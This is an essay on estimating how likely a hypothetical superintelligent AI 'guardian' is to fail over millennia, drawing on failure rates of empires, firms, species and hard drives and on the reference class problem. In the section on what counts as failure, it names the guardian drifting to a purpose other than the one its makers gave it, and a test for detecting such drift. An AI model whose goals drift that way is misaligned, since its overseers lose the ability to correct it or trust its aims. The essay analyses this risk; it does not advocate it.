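# Combining reference classes to estimate an AI guardian's long-run risk of failure

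## What is being estimated, and why it has to be borrowed

An AI guardian is a hypothetical AI system, far more capable than any human, to which people would give lasting responsibility and power to protect humanity from existential catastrophe. An existential catastrophe is an event that ends humanity or permanently destroys most of its potential. The aim is to estimate the chance that such a guardian fails over centuries, millennia or longer. No guardian has ever existed, so nobody can measure their failure rate directly. Any estimate has to start from the failure rates of other things, such as states, institutions, species and machines, and include an argument about how well those rates apply to a guardian.

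### Why people propose a guardian, and why its lifetime matters

Engineered pathogens and other dangerous tools may become so cheap that a small group could do irreparable harm, and human institutions may be too slow to foresee each new threat. A superintelligent guardian might be able to watch for all of them at once. In *Why They Disagree* (2025), a study of people's reasoning about AI risk, five speakers argue similarly that advanced AI could neutralise threats like nuclear weapons, pathogens and climate change, so it is more likely to save humanity from itself than to destroy it.

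Bostrom (2005) described an older, related idea in *What is a Singleton?*. He defined a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top, able to prevent any threat to its own supremacy. One of his examples was a friendly superintelligent machine. He imagined that the inhabitants of such a world might hardly notice the machine, because it could limit itself to enforcing a few background conditions such as security. A singleton is attractive because it can solve coordination problems, above all arms races, that many independent powers may never solve.

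Bostrom also gave the main objection, that "all the eggs are in one basket." When an ordinary state goes wrong, its competitors overtake it, its neighbours may intervene, some of its people leave, and better-run countries offer a model for reform. None of this helps against a failed singleton. A guardian on which humanity has come to depend has the same weakness. It has no backup, so its failure may be final.

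A calculation in *High risk, low reward*, by the philosopher David Thorstad, helps show why the guardian's long-run risk matters. If humanity runs a constant risk *r* of extinction in each century, it can expect (1 − *r*)/*r* further centuries, which is four at a risk of 20% and almost a thousand at 0.1%. Thorstad concludes that preventing a catastrophe now has astronomical value only if the risk soon drops to a very low level and stays there, and he doubts that growing wisdom or wealth would bring that about. In a footnote he sets aside the possibility that AI might do it by putting civilisation under a single entity capable of managing existential risks, which is the guardian considered here. If the guardian's failure would be final, humanity's risk can't be lower than the guardian's own risk of failing, however well it deals with everything else.

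### What counts as failure

A guardian can fail in three ways. A war or disaster can destroy every copy of it. It can keep running but lose the ability to protect, because a rival has taken away its power or a new threat is too strong for it. Or it can remain intact and powerful but switch to a purpose other than the one its makers gave it.

A guardian has not failed if it shuts itself down because its purpose requires it to. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2023), in *AGI and Lock-in*, make the same allowance for AI-run institutions, which they expect to pursue their values until something external stops them "or until the values in question imply that they should stop".

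Change of purpose is the hardest kind of failure to identify. A guardian has to learn about the world, so when it judges a case differently from before, it may have drifted or it may have responded sensibly to new facts. Finnveden and colleagues suggest testing for drift by giving an earlier copy of the system a faithful summary of what the later one now wants. If the earlier copy is confident that the later one has broken a rule the earlier copy never wanted broken, the system's values have drifted.

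Even with a test like that, how long a purpose appears to last depends a lot on how strict the judge is. William MacAskill, in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), a paper on whether events this century could shape the very long run, remarks that the liberal values in the US Constitution have persisted "in modified but recognisable form" for over 250 years. A judge who counts any modification as a change of purpose would date the failure to an early amendment, while one who requires only a recognisable form would find no failure in the same history.

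### Hazard rate and survival probability

The hazard rate is the chance of failure per year, given survival so far. The survival probability is the chance of no failure up to time *t*. If the hazard rate is a constant *h*, a guardian survives one year with probability 1 − *h* and *t* years with probability $(1-h)^t$, which is approximately $e^{-ht}$ for small *h*.

Take a hazard of 1 in 1,000 a year. It sounds modest; a person with that yearly risk of dying would not think about it much. After 1,000 years the survival probability is $e^{-1}$, or 37%. After 10,000 years it is $e^{-10}$, about 1 in 22,000, and after 100,000 years it is zero for every practical purpose. Each tenfold cut in the hazard buys a tenfold longer life:

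| Hazard per year | 1,000 years | 10,000 years | 100,000 years | 1 million years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 37% | 0.005% | practically 0 | practically 0 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 90% | 37% | 0.005% | practically 0 |
| 1 in 1 million | 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |

An even chance of lasting a million years needs a hazard of about 1 in 1.4 million a year.

A guardian's estimated chance of lasting depends on what counts as failure. Suppose, for illustration, that the yearly hazard of destruction is 1 in 100,000, that of disablement 9 in 100,000, and that of a change of purpose 90 in 100,000, for a total of 1 in 1,000. Counting only destruction gives a 99% chance of lasting 1,000 years. Adding disablement lowers it to 90%, and adding change of purpose lowers it to 37%. Two people who agree on every fact about a guardian can therefore give estimates this far apart because they define failure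 differently.

The economist Nicholas Stern also used the figure of 1 in 1,000 a year, as a guess about humanity's own extinction. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, a critique of Thorstad, cites another economist, Yew-Kwang Ng, for the view that Stern exaggerated the risk by at least a factor of ten. The first two rows of the table therefore also show the gap between Stern and Ng.

The same 0.1% appears in *a simple model of agi deployment risk*, a forum post on when to switch on a superintelligent system that might defend humanity or destroy it. The post argues that a constant background risk makes extinction certain eventually, so any gamble on the defender will at some point beat waiting. It also notes that a risk of a few per cent came out as rational surprisingly easily. But the model assumes that nothing more can go wrong after a successful deployment. If the guardian has a constant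 hazard of its own, it is also certain to fail eventually, and switching it on replaces one hazard with another, which helps only if the guardian's is lower.

The assumption of a constant hazard may be wrong, for a reason MacAskill calls "lock-in escape velocity". A world government that is very likely to hold power for 10 years can use that time to secure itself for another 20, then use those 20 to secure another 40, and so on. Suppose the chance of collapse in the first decade is 10%. If the hazard stayed constant at that rate, the chance of lasting 1,000 years would be about 1 in 38,000. If each stage instead carries a 10% chance of collapse but is twice as long as the last, the chance of lasting 1,000 years is about 50%, and the chance of lasting a million years is still about 17%. If the chance of collapse also halves from each stage to the next, the chance of survival never falls below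 about 81%.

How the hazard changes over time can therefore matter more than its starting value. MacAskill describes a way the hazard could fall, which requires the group in power to use each stage well enough to earn the next one. He gives no example of a hazard that fell this way for long.

### Borrowing a rate from other cases

Finnveden and colleagues call an institution "stable" if a hyper-informed observer who had watched the course of millions of civilisations similar to ours would expect it to last. An ideal estimate would rest on such observations, but nobody has observed more than one civilisation. People instead use reference classes, which are sets of past cases that they treat as similar enough to the new case for their failure rate to inform its own.

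An outside view is an estimate based on the record of similar cases, while an inside view is based on reasoning about how the particular case works. A buyer who wants to know how long a second-hand car will run can look up how long cars of that make and age usually last, which is the outside view, or inspect the engine, which is the inside view. Both methods work well for cars because there are many similar cars on record and mechanics understand engines. An AI guardian has no mechanism to inspect yet, and the only records available are of other kinds of things.

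Freitas Groff (2023), in *AI Reference Classes*, tried the outside view on a related question, whether superhuman AI would cause human extinction or take over the world. He collected sets of events that such an outcome could plausibly have seemed representative of in advance, and used them to get benchmark likelihoods. He says this required many judgement calls, and he encourages readers to update his figures intuitively rather than treat them as final.

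There is no settled way to do that updating. According to *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk*, it seems "pretty much impossible" to merge an inside view with an outside view in any deep way, and that may well be right. We can still use a cruder procedure, starting from the borrowed rates and adjusting the result up or down, with a stated reason for each adjustment so that a reader who rejects the reason can undo it.

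### Could a lasting guardian be built, and would this one last?

The sharpest disagreement about the guardian's lifetime comes from two bodies of evidence that barely overlap. Finnveden and colleagues argue that institutions run by artificial general intelligence (AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as a human) could pursue almost any set of values for millions and perhaps trillions of years. MacAskill draws on this argument and thinks it reasonably likely that events in our lifetimes will have effects that last about as long as civilisation does. But no human institution so far has lasted even ten thousand years. Thorstad accepts that a new institution might last several centuries, but finds it hard to believe that any institution people establish today to combat these risks will "stand or spawn descendants millions of years hence".

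Some of this disagreement goes away once we separate feasibility (whether a lasting guardian could be built) from likelihood (whether the one people actually build would last). *AGI and Lock-in* is explicitly mostly about feasibility. Its longest lifetimes assume that a large majority of the world's economic and military powers agree to set up the institution and give it the power to defend itself, and that its builders invest enough in keeping it stable. The paper suggests that people could probably solve the problem of giving an AI system the intended goals, given sufficient time and effort, but it leaves aside whether anyone will take the time. It calls the arguments about preserving information and preventing disruption solid, and expresses less confidence that the system's values would never drift. In the terms used here, it treats destruction as the smallest concern and change of purpose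 as the largest.

The best feasible design sets only an upper limit on how long a guardian is likely to last. Suppose that a guardian with practically no hazard is possible, but that builders under pressure from rivals achieve it only one time in ten and otherwise build one with a hazard of 1 in 1,000 per year. The chance that their guardian lasts 10,000 years is then about 10%. That chance would rise if builders were more likely to achieve the best design, but not if the best design were made even safer.

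MacAskill does make claims about likelihood, though he is not confident in them. He replies to the historical record by arguing that past upheaval need not continue, just as a roulette ball moves unpredictably while the wheel spins but still settles in a slot. Past rulers died, could not fix their successors' values and could not build institutions that reliably carried out their wishes after their deaths. He expects technology to remove these limits. One reader of Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, MacAskill's short summary of the paper, objected that several such undying institutions with conflicting values might fight each other, in which case something like natural selection would continue.

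MacAskill's claim also differs from a claim about how long the guardian would keep its purpose, because he asks whether somebody's values or power could persist. A dictator's AI-enforced constitution would count. So would a guardian that dropped its purpose in year 50 and then served another for a million years, even though that guardian failed in year 50. Evidence that AI could make some order last is therefore weaker evidence that it would make this particular purpose last.

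What a person needs, then, is a likelihood for a guardian that real people would build, with all three kinds of failure counted. Getting there takes these steps:

1. Fix what counts as failure and over what span of time.
2. Choose several reference classes, since no single one is the right one.
3. Turn the record of each class into a hazard rate per year, so that the rates are comparable.
4. Combine the rates by a rule that fits the reason for having several of them.
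5. Set the weights, meaning the share of belief that each class gets.
6. Adjust the result for what is special about a guardian, which is where the inside view comes in.
7. Check whether any actual record rules out some of the answers, whatever the weights.

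## Why no single reference class is the right one

A guardian belongs to many reference classes at once. It is a machine, and it holds power over people, as a state does. People set it up for a purpose, as they do a court or a church. If it copies itself, it also resembles a lineage of organisms. Members of these classes fail at very different rates, and nobody has found an agreed rule for choosing which rate to apply to the guardian, a difficulty known as the reference class problem.

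The English logician John Venn wrote about the reference class problem in the nineteenth century. Hans Reichenbach, a philosopher who equated probabilities with frequencies, later wrote that a single event "may be incorporated in many reference classes, from which different probabilities will result" (quoted in Höltgen 2026, *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions*).

Suppose a thousand people watch a rodeo and only twenty of them paid. Ten of the crowd are former Boy Scouts, nine of whom paid, and three are Canadians, two of whom paid. Alfred is a Canadian and a former Scout. The chance that he sneaked in is 98% based on the whole crowd, 10% based on the Scouts and 33% based on the Canadians. The class of Canadian former Scouts would be the natural one to use, but Alfred is its only member. Reichenbach advised gathering more information about the overlap in such cases.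 That might be possible at a rodeo, but the overlap of the classes an AI guardian belongs to has no members until someone builds such a guardian.

Giving up the idea that probabilities are frequencies does not help much. The philosopher Alan Hájek, whose work Höltgen takes up, argued that every account of probability that offers real guidance requires choosing a reference class in some form. On the classical account, a probability is the share of equally possible cases in which the event happens, so someone has to decide what the cases are. *On the Preference for More Specific Reference Classes*, by Thorn, gives the example of a group with small, medium and large members in the ratio 1:8:1. The chance that an unknown member is large is one in ten if the cases are the members, but one in three if the cases are the three sizes.

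On the subjectivist account, a probability is a person's degree of belief. If any consistent set of beliefs is acceptable, the reference class problem disappears, but there is no reason to consult the probability before making a decision. If the beliefs must fit the record, the person has to choose which record to use. *The Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case* (Devanesan, 2023) makes this point about medicine, arguing against a proposal that doctors should treat a patient's probability as a degree of belief. The doctor would still have to decide which objective considerations should count.

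Hájek thought half of the problem could go away. He argued that an event has no single true probability, because a probability is always conditional on some description. A guardian can, without contradiction, have a tiny chance of lasting 10,000 years given that it fails the way states do, and an excellent chance given that it fails the way species do. We still have the practical problem of deciding which condition to act on.

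### The narrowest class with good data

The usual advice is to take the narrowest class for which good data exist. A life insurer would rather know the death rate of 50-year-old smokers than of all 50-year-olds.

Thorn gives an argument for preferring the most specific class, a preference most earlier writers had found obvious. He compares policies that give the same probability to any two cases the forecaster cannot tell apart. Among these, using the frequency in the most specific class is at least as accurate as any other policy, on every scoring rule that rewards forecasters for reporting their honest beliefs. This is because the best single probability to give every member of a class is the class's actual frequency.

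Suppose that half of 100 institutions have a written constitution, and that over a century 10% of those fail, compared with 50% of the rest. A forecaster who gives every institution a 30% chance of failure, the overall rate, has an average squared error of 0.21. A forecaster who gives 10% to the institutions with a constitution and 50% to those without has an average squared error of 0.17.

Thorn states that the result requires the forecaster to have a definite frequency, or at least a definite expected frequency, for every class involved. It concerns total accuracy over all members of the class, or expected accuracy for a member drawn at random. The argument doesn't apply to someone who prefers a scoring rule that rewards reporting probabilities different from one's beliefs, such as a linear rule.

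None of these conditions holds for the guardian. Its narrowest class, superintelligent AI systems that people have entrusted with humanity's safety, has no members. We therefore have to broaden the class, and the estimate depends on which feature we drop first. Dropping "superintelligent" leaves software that people trust with safety tasks, which has a record of decades at most and is often retired because its owner buys something newer. Dropping "AI" leaves institutions with power and a duty to protect, which are mostly states. Dropping the duty to protect leaves agents that had no serious rival, such as some empires and, on a loose reading, dominant species.

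The advice to use the narrowest class can only rank a class against a wider one that contains it. Software, states and dominant species do not contain one another, so the advice gives no way to choose among them, and the choice greatly changes the estimate. If we take round figures for annual failure risk of 1 in 1,000 for states and 1 in 1 million for species, the guardian's chance of lasting 10,000 years is practically zero using states and 99% using species. Requiring good data makes the problem worse, because it favours classes with good records, such as light bulbs, even if they have little in common with the guardian.

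Thorn recognizes that the preference for narrow classes can go too far. The narrowest class contains only the case in question, so its failure rate is either zero or one, and nobody learns which until the case is over. He proposes estimating the narrow class's frequency from a broad one. In his example, 25 of the 100 soldiers in a company are non-commissioned officers. Either two or three of the command unit's ten members are such officers, but nobody knows which. Counting the possible ten-person units of each kind makes two slightly more likely than three, and the expected share comes out just under 25%. The narrow class therefore has roughly the same expected rate as the broad one when nothing else distinguishes it.

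This works because the command unit is part of the company. A guardian is not a kind of state or a kind of species, so neither gives us a larger group that contains it and whose members we could count. Even where such a group exists, Thorn notes, the inference assumes that the case is as likely to have the property as a randomly drawn member. He calls the question of when that assumption is reasonable an open problem. People disagree about whether it holds for a guardian.

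### Many predictions are easier than one

The problem is much less serious when someone makes many predictions and sees the results. Suppose a hospital has two statistical models that predict which patients will be readmitted. Both match the actual readmission rate in every group anyone has checked, yet they often disagree about individual patients. The hospital can take the patients whose risk is at least five percentage points higher under the first model than under the second, and count how many are readmitted. The models' average forecasts for that group differ by at least five points, so at least one must be off by 2.5 points or more. The hospital corrects that model, which lowers its squared error, and looks for the next group on which the two disagree.

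This procedure provably ends, because each correction removes at least a certain amount of error and the error cannot fall below zero. If the models start with a squared error of 0.1 or less, about 800 rounds and 34,000 patients are enough to bring them within five points of each other on 95% of patients. Two well-supported models therefore can't go on disagreeing about a large share of cases, but they can still disagree about a single patient such as Alice. With a guardian there is only one case, and its outcome may not be known for thousands of years.

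Höltgen goes further and says that the reference class problem "is not actually a problem". On his account, every probability comes from a prediction method, which is a choice of features and a way of turning them into a number. He values these probabilities for their calibration, meaning that they add up to the number of events that happen. For example, about 60 of 100 events forecast at 0.6 should occur. When doctors told Angelina Jolie that she had an 87% risk of breast cancer, they had presumably grouped her with women who carry the same gene mutation. Other doctors might have grouped her differently, and both sets of forecasts could be calibrated over their patients. On Höltgen's view, people should pick the method they expect to be calibrated on the set of cases they care about.

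That is a good answer for an insurer. Höltgen concedes that it is weaker for someone who makes only a few high-stakes decisions, because forecasts for so few cases are unlikely to be calibrated. A 40% forecast for a single guardian cannot be calibrated at all, since the guardian either lasts or doesn't. He suggests caution about risk in such cases, but adds that a method's good past record still gives some reason to trust its next prediction. He supports this with a bound showing that if a method's average error over a whole population is 0.2, fewer than 0.4% of possible samples of 500 cases would make the error look smaller than 0.05. This is reassuring only if the next case comes from the same population as the sample.

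### Reference class tennis

Robin Hanson, an economist, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, have disagreed for years about whether the next case comes from the same population as past cases. They were debating the arrival of advanced AI, but nearly the same argument applies to the guardian.

Yudkowsky and Hanson had an early debate about this in October 2005 on the extropy-chat mailing list. Yudkowsky argued that an outside view needs data that are close to independent draws from one distribution, and that no past situation resembled the arrival of AI closely enough. Hanson replied that useful comparisons don't require such strict similarity. He suggested collecting all the cases in which someone predicted an event and said that nothing like it had ever happened, then checking what fraction of the predictions came true and how long they took.

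Yudkowsky (2005), in *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts*, argued that one cannot simply choose a reference class for AI, because whoever proposes one already has a good idea of what it will show. He asked why the class should not be predictions about technology, or predictions by people whose names end in "N". There is also no existing list of members, so the person who wants the answer decides which cases count, and will probably remember the ones that suit them. By contrast, he wrote, a team writing a high-school curriculum could compare itself with other curriculum projects, and an expert could report how those had gone.

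The dispute came up again in 2010 on the forum LessWrong. A contributor called taw argued that people should dismiss the "singularity", a rapid transformation of the world by self-improving AI, because it belongs with beliefs in the coming of a new world, which have a success rate of zero. He treated cryonics (freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them) the same way, as one more promise of eternal life. Readers proposed other classes, and one grouped cryonics with techniques for recovering from what used to be irreversible death, such as heart transplants and resuscitation, which have done rather well.

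Yudkowsky (2010), in *"Outside View!" as Conversation-Halter*, used the name "reference class tennis" for disputes in which each side argues from its own reference class. Hanson's class was the few occasions when growth suddenly sped up, with animal brains, humans, farming and industry, and he extrapolated from them to a future economy that doubles every week or two. Yudkowsky said that if he had to play, he would choose the origin of life and the origin of human design, and conclude that people who expect continuity end up looking absurdly conservative. Whatever happened, someone could say afterwards that it resembled their class.

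Yudkowsky's main argument was that the outside view had earned its reputation on problems where the new case resembles past cases as much as they resemble each other. For example, a student says that she planned to finish her last three assignments 10, 9 and 10 days early, and actually finished 1, 1 and 2 days early. She now plans to finish the next one 8 days early. The sensible prediction is one day early, and her reasons why this time is different deserve little weight, because the forecaster is drawing another ball from "the same barrel". A jump from farming to self-improving AI does not fit this pattern. In such cases Yudkowsky preferred to reason about causes and make only weak, vague predictions.

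In the comments, Hanson objected that he had never tried to stop the discussion. He saw inside and outside views as ends of a continuum and thought the important question was how well grounded a person's categories are. He argued that Yudkowsky's own terms, "intelligence" and "self-improving", are also categories that leave out detail. Hanson proposed that both sides openly discuss the categories they use, including how reliable and ambiguous they are and how well they have served others who relied on them. Yudkowsky thought it better to drop the labels, list the underlying events as bare facts, and see how much they imply about the new case.

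Yudkowsky is right about the homework studies. They show that people forecast badly when they ignore a close record of their own behaviour, which does not justify comparing a guardian to the Roman Empire. But he did not show that reasoning about causes works better where the record is thin. One commenter reminded him that Philip Tetlock's research on political forecasts had found that simple statistical models generally beat experts, including those who reasoned from a coherent theory. Politics is very different from homework, so the outside view works over a wider range than Yudkowsky's example covers, though nobody has shown that it works for unprecedented technology.

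Hanson's demand for a track record applies to both sides. It does not by itself justify his category of growth spurts, which has only four members, but it does help in choosing a reference class for the guardian. Scholars have long used the category "state" to compare how political orders rise and collapse, and have found it of some use, while "entity with permanent responsibility for humanity" has no such record.

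People can also easily pick a reference class for guardians that supports the view they already hold. A pessimist can choose regimes that promised to last forever, all of which have ended or will, while an optimist can choose genes that organisms have copied almost unchanged for over a billion years. Both are analogies by Yudkowsky's test, because a guardian differs from any state more than states differ from one another. Its "officials" could be identical copies, and it may never have to replace its founders. An analogy can still inform an estimate, but only one with a wide range, and using several analogies that fail in different ways is safer than relying on one.

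### A class presupposes a model

Manheim argues in *Multitudinous outside views* that even the outside view depends on the forecaster's opinions, because "models induce reference classes." His example is predicting how long the North Korean ruler Kim Jong-Un will live, where each choice of class comes from a belief about what Kim is likely to die of. A demographer looks at North Korean men of 37, whose life expectancy is 68. Someone who thinks in terms of heredity looks at the family: a brother who died at 46, a father who reached 70 and a grandfather who reached 82. A political scientist looks at dictators, then at dictators of small countries, and finally at dictators of small nuclear powers who know that Gaddafi was killed after giving up his weapons programme, a class with no other members.

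Manheim's other example shows how a better model can make the choice of reference class less important. Tesla's share price had been between $200 and $1,000 for 90% of the past year but was now $1,800, so the past range was useless for predicting the price six months ahead. In the comments, he explains that a forecaster who treats prices as a random walk uses other cases to estimate how much prices fluctuate, so the choice of similar shares matters less.

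A guardian has no single correct reference class, but for a particular way it could fail, we can often identify the relevant records, or at least a short list of candidates. States and empires are relevant to the risk that rivals overthrow it, because rivals overthrew many of them. Records of things that people or organisms copied, such as legal codes or genomes, are relevant to the risk that its purpose changes as it copies and revises itself. Records of engineered systems are relevant to the risk of a hidden fault.

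The phrase "outside view" causes part of the confusion. It originally meant forecasting from a reference class, but people now also use it for extending a trend, deferring to experts, averaging several models, correcting for a suspected bias, or distrusting a claim that sounds like science fiction. All of these can be reasonable, but the homework studies support only the original practice. If someone says that "on the outside view" no guardian would last a century, we should ask which reference class and data they are using. If they have only a feeling that the idea is strange, they should defend that feeling separately.

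### Rules for admitting a class

In his 2005 message, Yudkowsky warned against any list of criteria for a good reference class. He thought it would only invite people to argue that their favourite class meets the criteria, and that each added criterion would give them another chance to cheat. The rules below can't make a class right, but they are worth having if an outsider can notice when someone breaks them, so each comes with a warning sign.

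1. Name the shared cause of failure. For every class, write a sentence of the form "these things end because of X, and X could end a guardian too." For empires, X might be defeat by a coalition of rivals. The warning sign is an X that names a resemblance instead of a cause, such as "both are powerful" or "both are meant to last." A quick check is to imagine X removed. If empires would have lasted much longer without hostile coalitions, but the guardian's prospects would be the same, the class should go.

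2. Fix the list before looking at the rates. Nobody can do this perfectly, since everyone knows that species tend to outlast governments. It is still possible to write down the classes and the rules for membership, date the document, and have someone else collect the numbers. Late additions that all push the estimate the same way are a bad sign. So are odd qualifications in a definition, especially ones that depend on the outcome. "Monasteries founded before 1100 that still exist" is a class without a single failure, because survival is a condition of entry.

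3. Include the class an opponent would pick. The way to find out is to show the list to somebody who expects the opposite result and ask what is missing. If they name a class straight away, and the only reason for leaving it out is its rate, the list is a serve in a game of tennis. The opponent's class still has to pass the first rule. Regimes that promised to last forever do badly here, because the promise was not what ended them. What they do record is how often people who promise permanence are wrong, which is a reason to be suspicious of an optimistic estimator but not a failure rate for the guardian.

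4. Merge near-duplicates. Empires, dynasties and states look like three classes, but the fall of Constantinople in 1453 would appear in the record of each. The warning sign is that the same events turn up under several headings, or that correcting one date changes two rates.

The last rule is the easiest to break by accident, and breaking it has a large effect. If we use the earlier round figures, with political orders and machines failing at 1 in 1,000 a year and species at 1 in 1 million, and weight the three classes equally, the average chance of lasting 10,000 years is 33%. A pessimist who splits political orders into empires, dynasties and states gets 20%, while an optimist who splits species into mammals, molluscs and flowering plants gets 59%.

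## Collecting the candidate classes and their failure rates

Political orders, firms, living things and machines all fail in ways that a guardian might share, and people have measured how long they last. Historians dated empires, investors tracked shares and palaeontologists sorted fossils, each for their own purposes and with their own definition of an ending. Comparing their results requires converting them to one unit, the hazard rate per year.

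### From a record to a rate

Suppose researchers follow five firms for 30 years. Three close, after 5, 10 and 15 years, and two are still open at the end. The firms operated for a total of 5 + 10 + 15 + 30 + 30 = 90 years. Three failures in 90 years is a hazard of 1 in 30 a year, which is the best-fitting estimate if the hazard is constant. Leaving out the two open firms, because nobody knows yet how long they will last, would give three failures in 30 years, a hazard three times as high.

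The half-life of a class is the time by which half of its members have failed. With a constant hazard *h*, it is about 0.69/*h*, or 21 years for these firms. Their average lifetime is longer, at 30 years, because a few long-lived firms raise the average.

For each class we need to know the rate and also whether it rises or falls with age.

### States and empires

*The Life-Spans of Empires* (Arbesman, 2011) examined 41 empires that existed between 3000 BCE and 600 CE. They lasted about 220 years on average, which implies a hazard of roughly 1 in 220 a year. Their lifetimes were close to exponentially distributed, so an empire's yearly chance of ending was about the same at age 20 as at age 200.

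Discover's *The fall of empires as an exponential distribution* reprinted his list of 41 durations, which average 215 years. Without Elam, a kingdom in what is now Iran that is listed at 1,000 years, the average drops to 196. The Elam figure comes from *Size and Duration of Empires* (Taagepera, 1978). Taagepera put a question mark beside it and suggested that Elam may look durable only because we know little about the periods when it broke down.

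Ciliberti (2025), in *On the Life Cycle of Empires*, repeated the exercise with 168 empires and also found a roughly exponential pattern, but with a mean lifespan of 298 years and a median of 210. The pattern holds fairly well for the first thousand years. An exponential curve with that mean predicts that about six of the 168 would outlast a millennium, and five did. The fit is worse after that, since the curve predicts 0.2 empires lasting 2,000 years, while Elam and the Pandyan dynasty of south India each lasted around that long by his dates.

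In *The vulnerability of aging states* (2023), Scheffer, van Nes and colleagues disagree with both about age. They applied survival analysis, a method used to study death rates in organisms, to premodern states and found that the risk of ending rose steeply for about two centuries and then levelled off. Their sample had 324 states, according to Washington State University's *Aging societies more vulnerable to collapse* (2023). A second database of 291 polities gave a similar result, according to Resilience's *States have a shelf life of about 200 years* (2024).

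It is hard to say who is right, but the evidence for ageing is a little stronger than the evidence against it, because it comes from a larger sample and two databases agree. Ciliberti found no significant departure from an exponential curve, which, as he points out, does not prove that the curve is correct. His test is also lenient, because he took the mean from the same data he tested. On the other hand, his lifetimes have a standard deviation of 310 years, almost equal to their mean, which is typical of a constant hazard. The samples also differ, since he counts only polities that ruled over subordinate ones.

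Whether the hazard is constant or rises with age matters over long spans. Suppose states last 200 years on average. If the hazard is constant, it is 0.5% a year, and about 1 state in 150 reaches 1,000 years. If the hazard instead climbs steadily from zero at the founding to a plateau at age 200, the plateau has to be about 0.9% a year to give the same average lifetime, and only about 1 state in 3,300 reaches 1,000 years.

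Young states may also look safe because a state that collapsed in its third year probably left few traces, and historians seldom listed it. Studies that do cover the early years can find them dangerous. *Cliophysics* applied reliability theory, which engineers use to study breakdowns, to African polities and treated a change of regime as a failure. In many countries the hazard was U-shaped, starting high, then holding steady, then rising again. Someone who uses mature states to estimate a guardian's risk in its first decades could miss this early danger, because the guardian would be new to power.

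The record of states gives some evidence about change of purpose as well as disablement by rivals, because a coup or a new dynasty can take over a working government and use it for other ends. But the record still counts a state as a survivor if its aims change slowly under the same flag. States also give little evidence about a guardian that has no rivals.

### Firms and other institutions

*The mortality of companies* (Daepp, Hamilton and colleagues, 2015) tracked 26,561 companies on North American stock markets between 1950 and 2009. A company's life began when it first reported sales in the database and ended when it stopped reporting them. About half of the companies had disappeared after ten years, whatever their business. The hazard hardly changed with age, except that fewer companies disappeared in their first few years than a constant hazard predicts, perhaps because newly listed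 companies have just raised a lot of money.

The estimated rate depends on how one treats companies that had not ended, as in the example of the five firms. The estimated hazard is 9.9% a year for companies that both entered and left during the study, and including the others lowers it to 5.8%. Daepp and colleagues extrapolated from a rate of roughly 10% and concluded that if there were 100 million companies, 4,500 might survive for 100 years and none for 200. At 5.8%, about 300,000 would survive for 100 years and about 900 for 200.

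Even the lower rate is too high for the oldest firms. Kongo Gumi, a Japanese company, began in AD 578 and went into liquidation in 2006. At 5.8% a year, the chance of lasting that long is about 1 in 10<sup>36</sup>. Some firms must have a much lower hazard than a typical listed company, so a single rate for "firms" averages over very different hazards.

Richmond and Roehner (2022), in *On the Mortality of Companies*, found that the annual hazard for American start-ups of 1947–1954 was close to 0.48 divided by the firm's age in years, or 4.8% at age ten. If it kept falling in the same way, about 2% of start-ups would still exist after 1,000 years, and 1 in 1,300 after a million. Those numbers shouldn't be believed, because the data stop at year ten and the forecast depends almost entirely on the assumed shape of the hazard after that. A constant hazard of 4.8% from year ten onwards would fit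 the same data but leave practically no firms in business after 1,000 years.

For a guardian, the most useful part of the company record is that mergers and acquisitions account for 45% of the endings. A company that another one buys may keep its staff and factories but loses control of its own course, much as a guardian would if a rival system absorbed it. The record is little help in estimating how often purposes change, because a company that drops the business its founders cared about and takes up another still counts as alive as long as it reports sales.

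Churches, universities and courts resemble a guardian more closely, because people set them up to serve a purpose for a long time. But estimating their failure rate requires a count of all that were founded, including those that vanished, and such counts rarely exist for very old institutions.

### Organisms and species

A ten-year-old in a rich country has roughly a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying within the year. Someone who had observed only ten-year-olds and assumed a constant hazard would expect people to live for 10,000 years on average. In adults, the risk of death doubles every 6–7 years according to Washington State University, or about every nine years on the slope that Richmond and Roehner give for the United States. But Grens's *Risk of Dying Levels Off in Super Old Age* describes a study of 3,836 very old Italians in which the yearly risk levelled off at about 50% after age 105.

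A guardian that has worked well for 30 years may be like the ten-year-old. Its record would be good evidence about its youth but weak evidence about its old age. It will have an old age only if it wears out, and a system that can replace its hardware may never wear out.

Palaeontologists usually put the typical duration of a species at between one and ten million years, depending on the group, with mammals near the bottom of the range. A duration of one million years corresponds to an extinction risk of about 1 in a million per year.

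The biologist Leigh Van Valen proposed in 1973 that this hazard, the chance that a group dies out in the next interval, does not depend on the group's age. *Laws of macroevolutionary expansion* states his law of constant extinction for groups in the same ecological context. Under this law, the share of groups still alive falls in a straight line on a graph with a logarithmic vertical axis.

The condition matters. *Dinosaur biodiversity declined well before the asteroid impact* estimated a parameter that equals 1 when age makes no difference and exceeds 1 when older species die out faster. For the Late Cretaceous as a whole it was 1.08, with a plausible range of 0.86 to 1.30, which supports Van Valen. For the last ten million years before the asteroid, when dinosaurs were already in decline, it was 1.48, so older species were at greater risk.

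*Multiple drivers and lineage-specific insect extinctions during the Permo–Triassic* found a stronger version of this in insects. During the mass extinction at the end of the Permian, about 252 million years ago, the parameter was 9.2. The study reports no effect of age in the calmer periods before and after, but this is weak support for a constant hazard, because the estimates of 2.3 and 1.8 had ranges wide enough to include both no effect and a large one. In other groups, such as carnivores, younger lineages were at greater risk. *Origins of Biodiversity* concludes that some dependence on age seems real, though its direction varies.

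Species give us evidence only about the risk of destruction. A species has no purpose to lose and no duty to protect anyone, and its genes can change a great deal while palaeontologists keep using the same name. Crocodile-like animals, for example, have persisted through several mass extinctions without having any task to perform. A guardian that lasted by adapting to its circumstances, as species do, could easily survive but lose its purpose.

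### Machines

Engineers have better failure data than historians, but for shorter periods. Backblaze, a data storage company, regularly publishes the number of failures among its hard drives. It has around 300,000 drives, and roughly 1% to 2% have failed annually in recent years. The company counts a drive as failed when it stops working or when warning signs lead staff to replace it. Failures tend to become more common once drives are several years old, and few drives stay in use for much more than a decade.

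At 1.5% a year, a single drive has a half-life of 46 years, which is longer than anyone has watched these drives. Data can last much longer than a drive, because people keep copies. If two drives hold the same data and staff replace a failed drive within a week, the data disappear only if the second drive fails during that week. The yearly chance of that is 2 × 0.015 × 0.015 × 7/365, or about 1 in 116,000.

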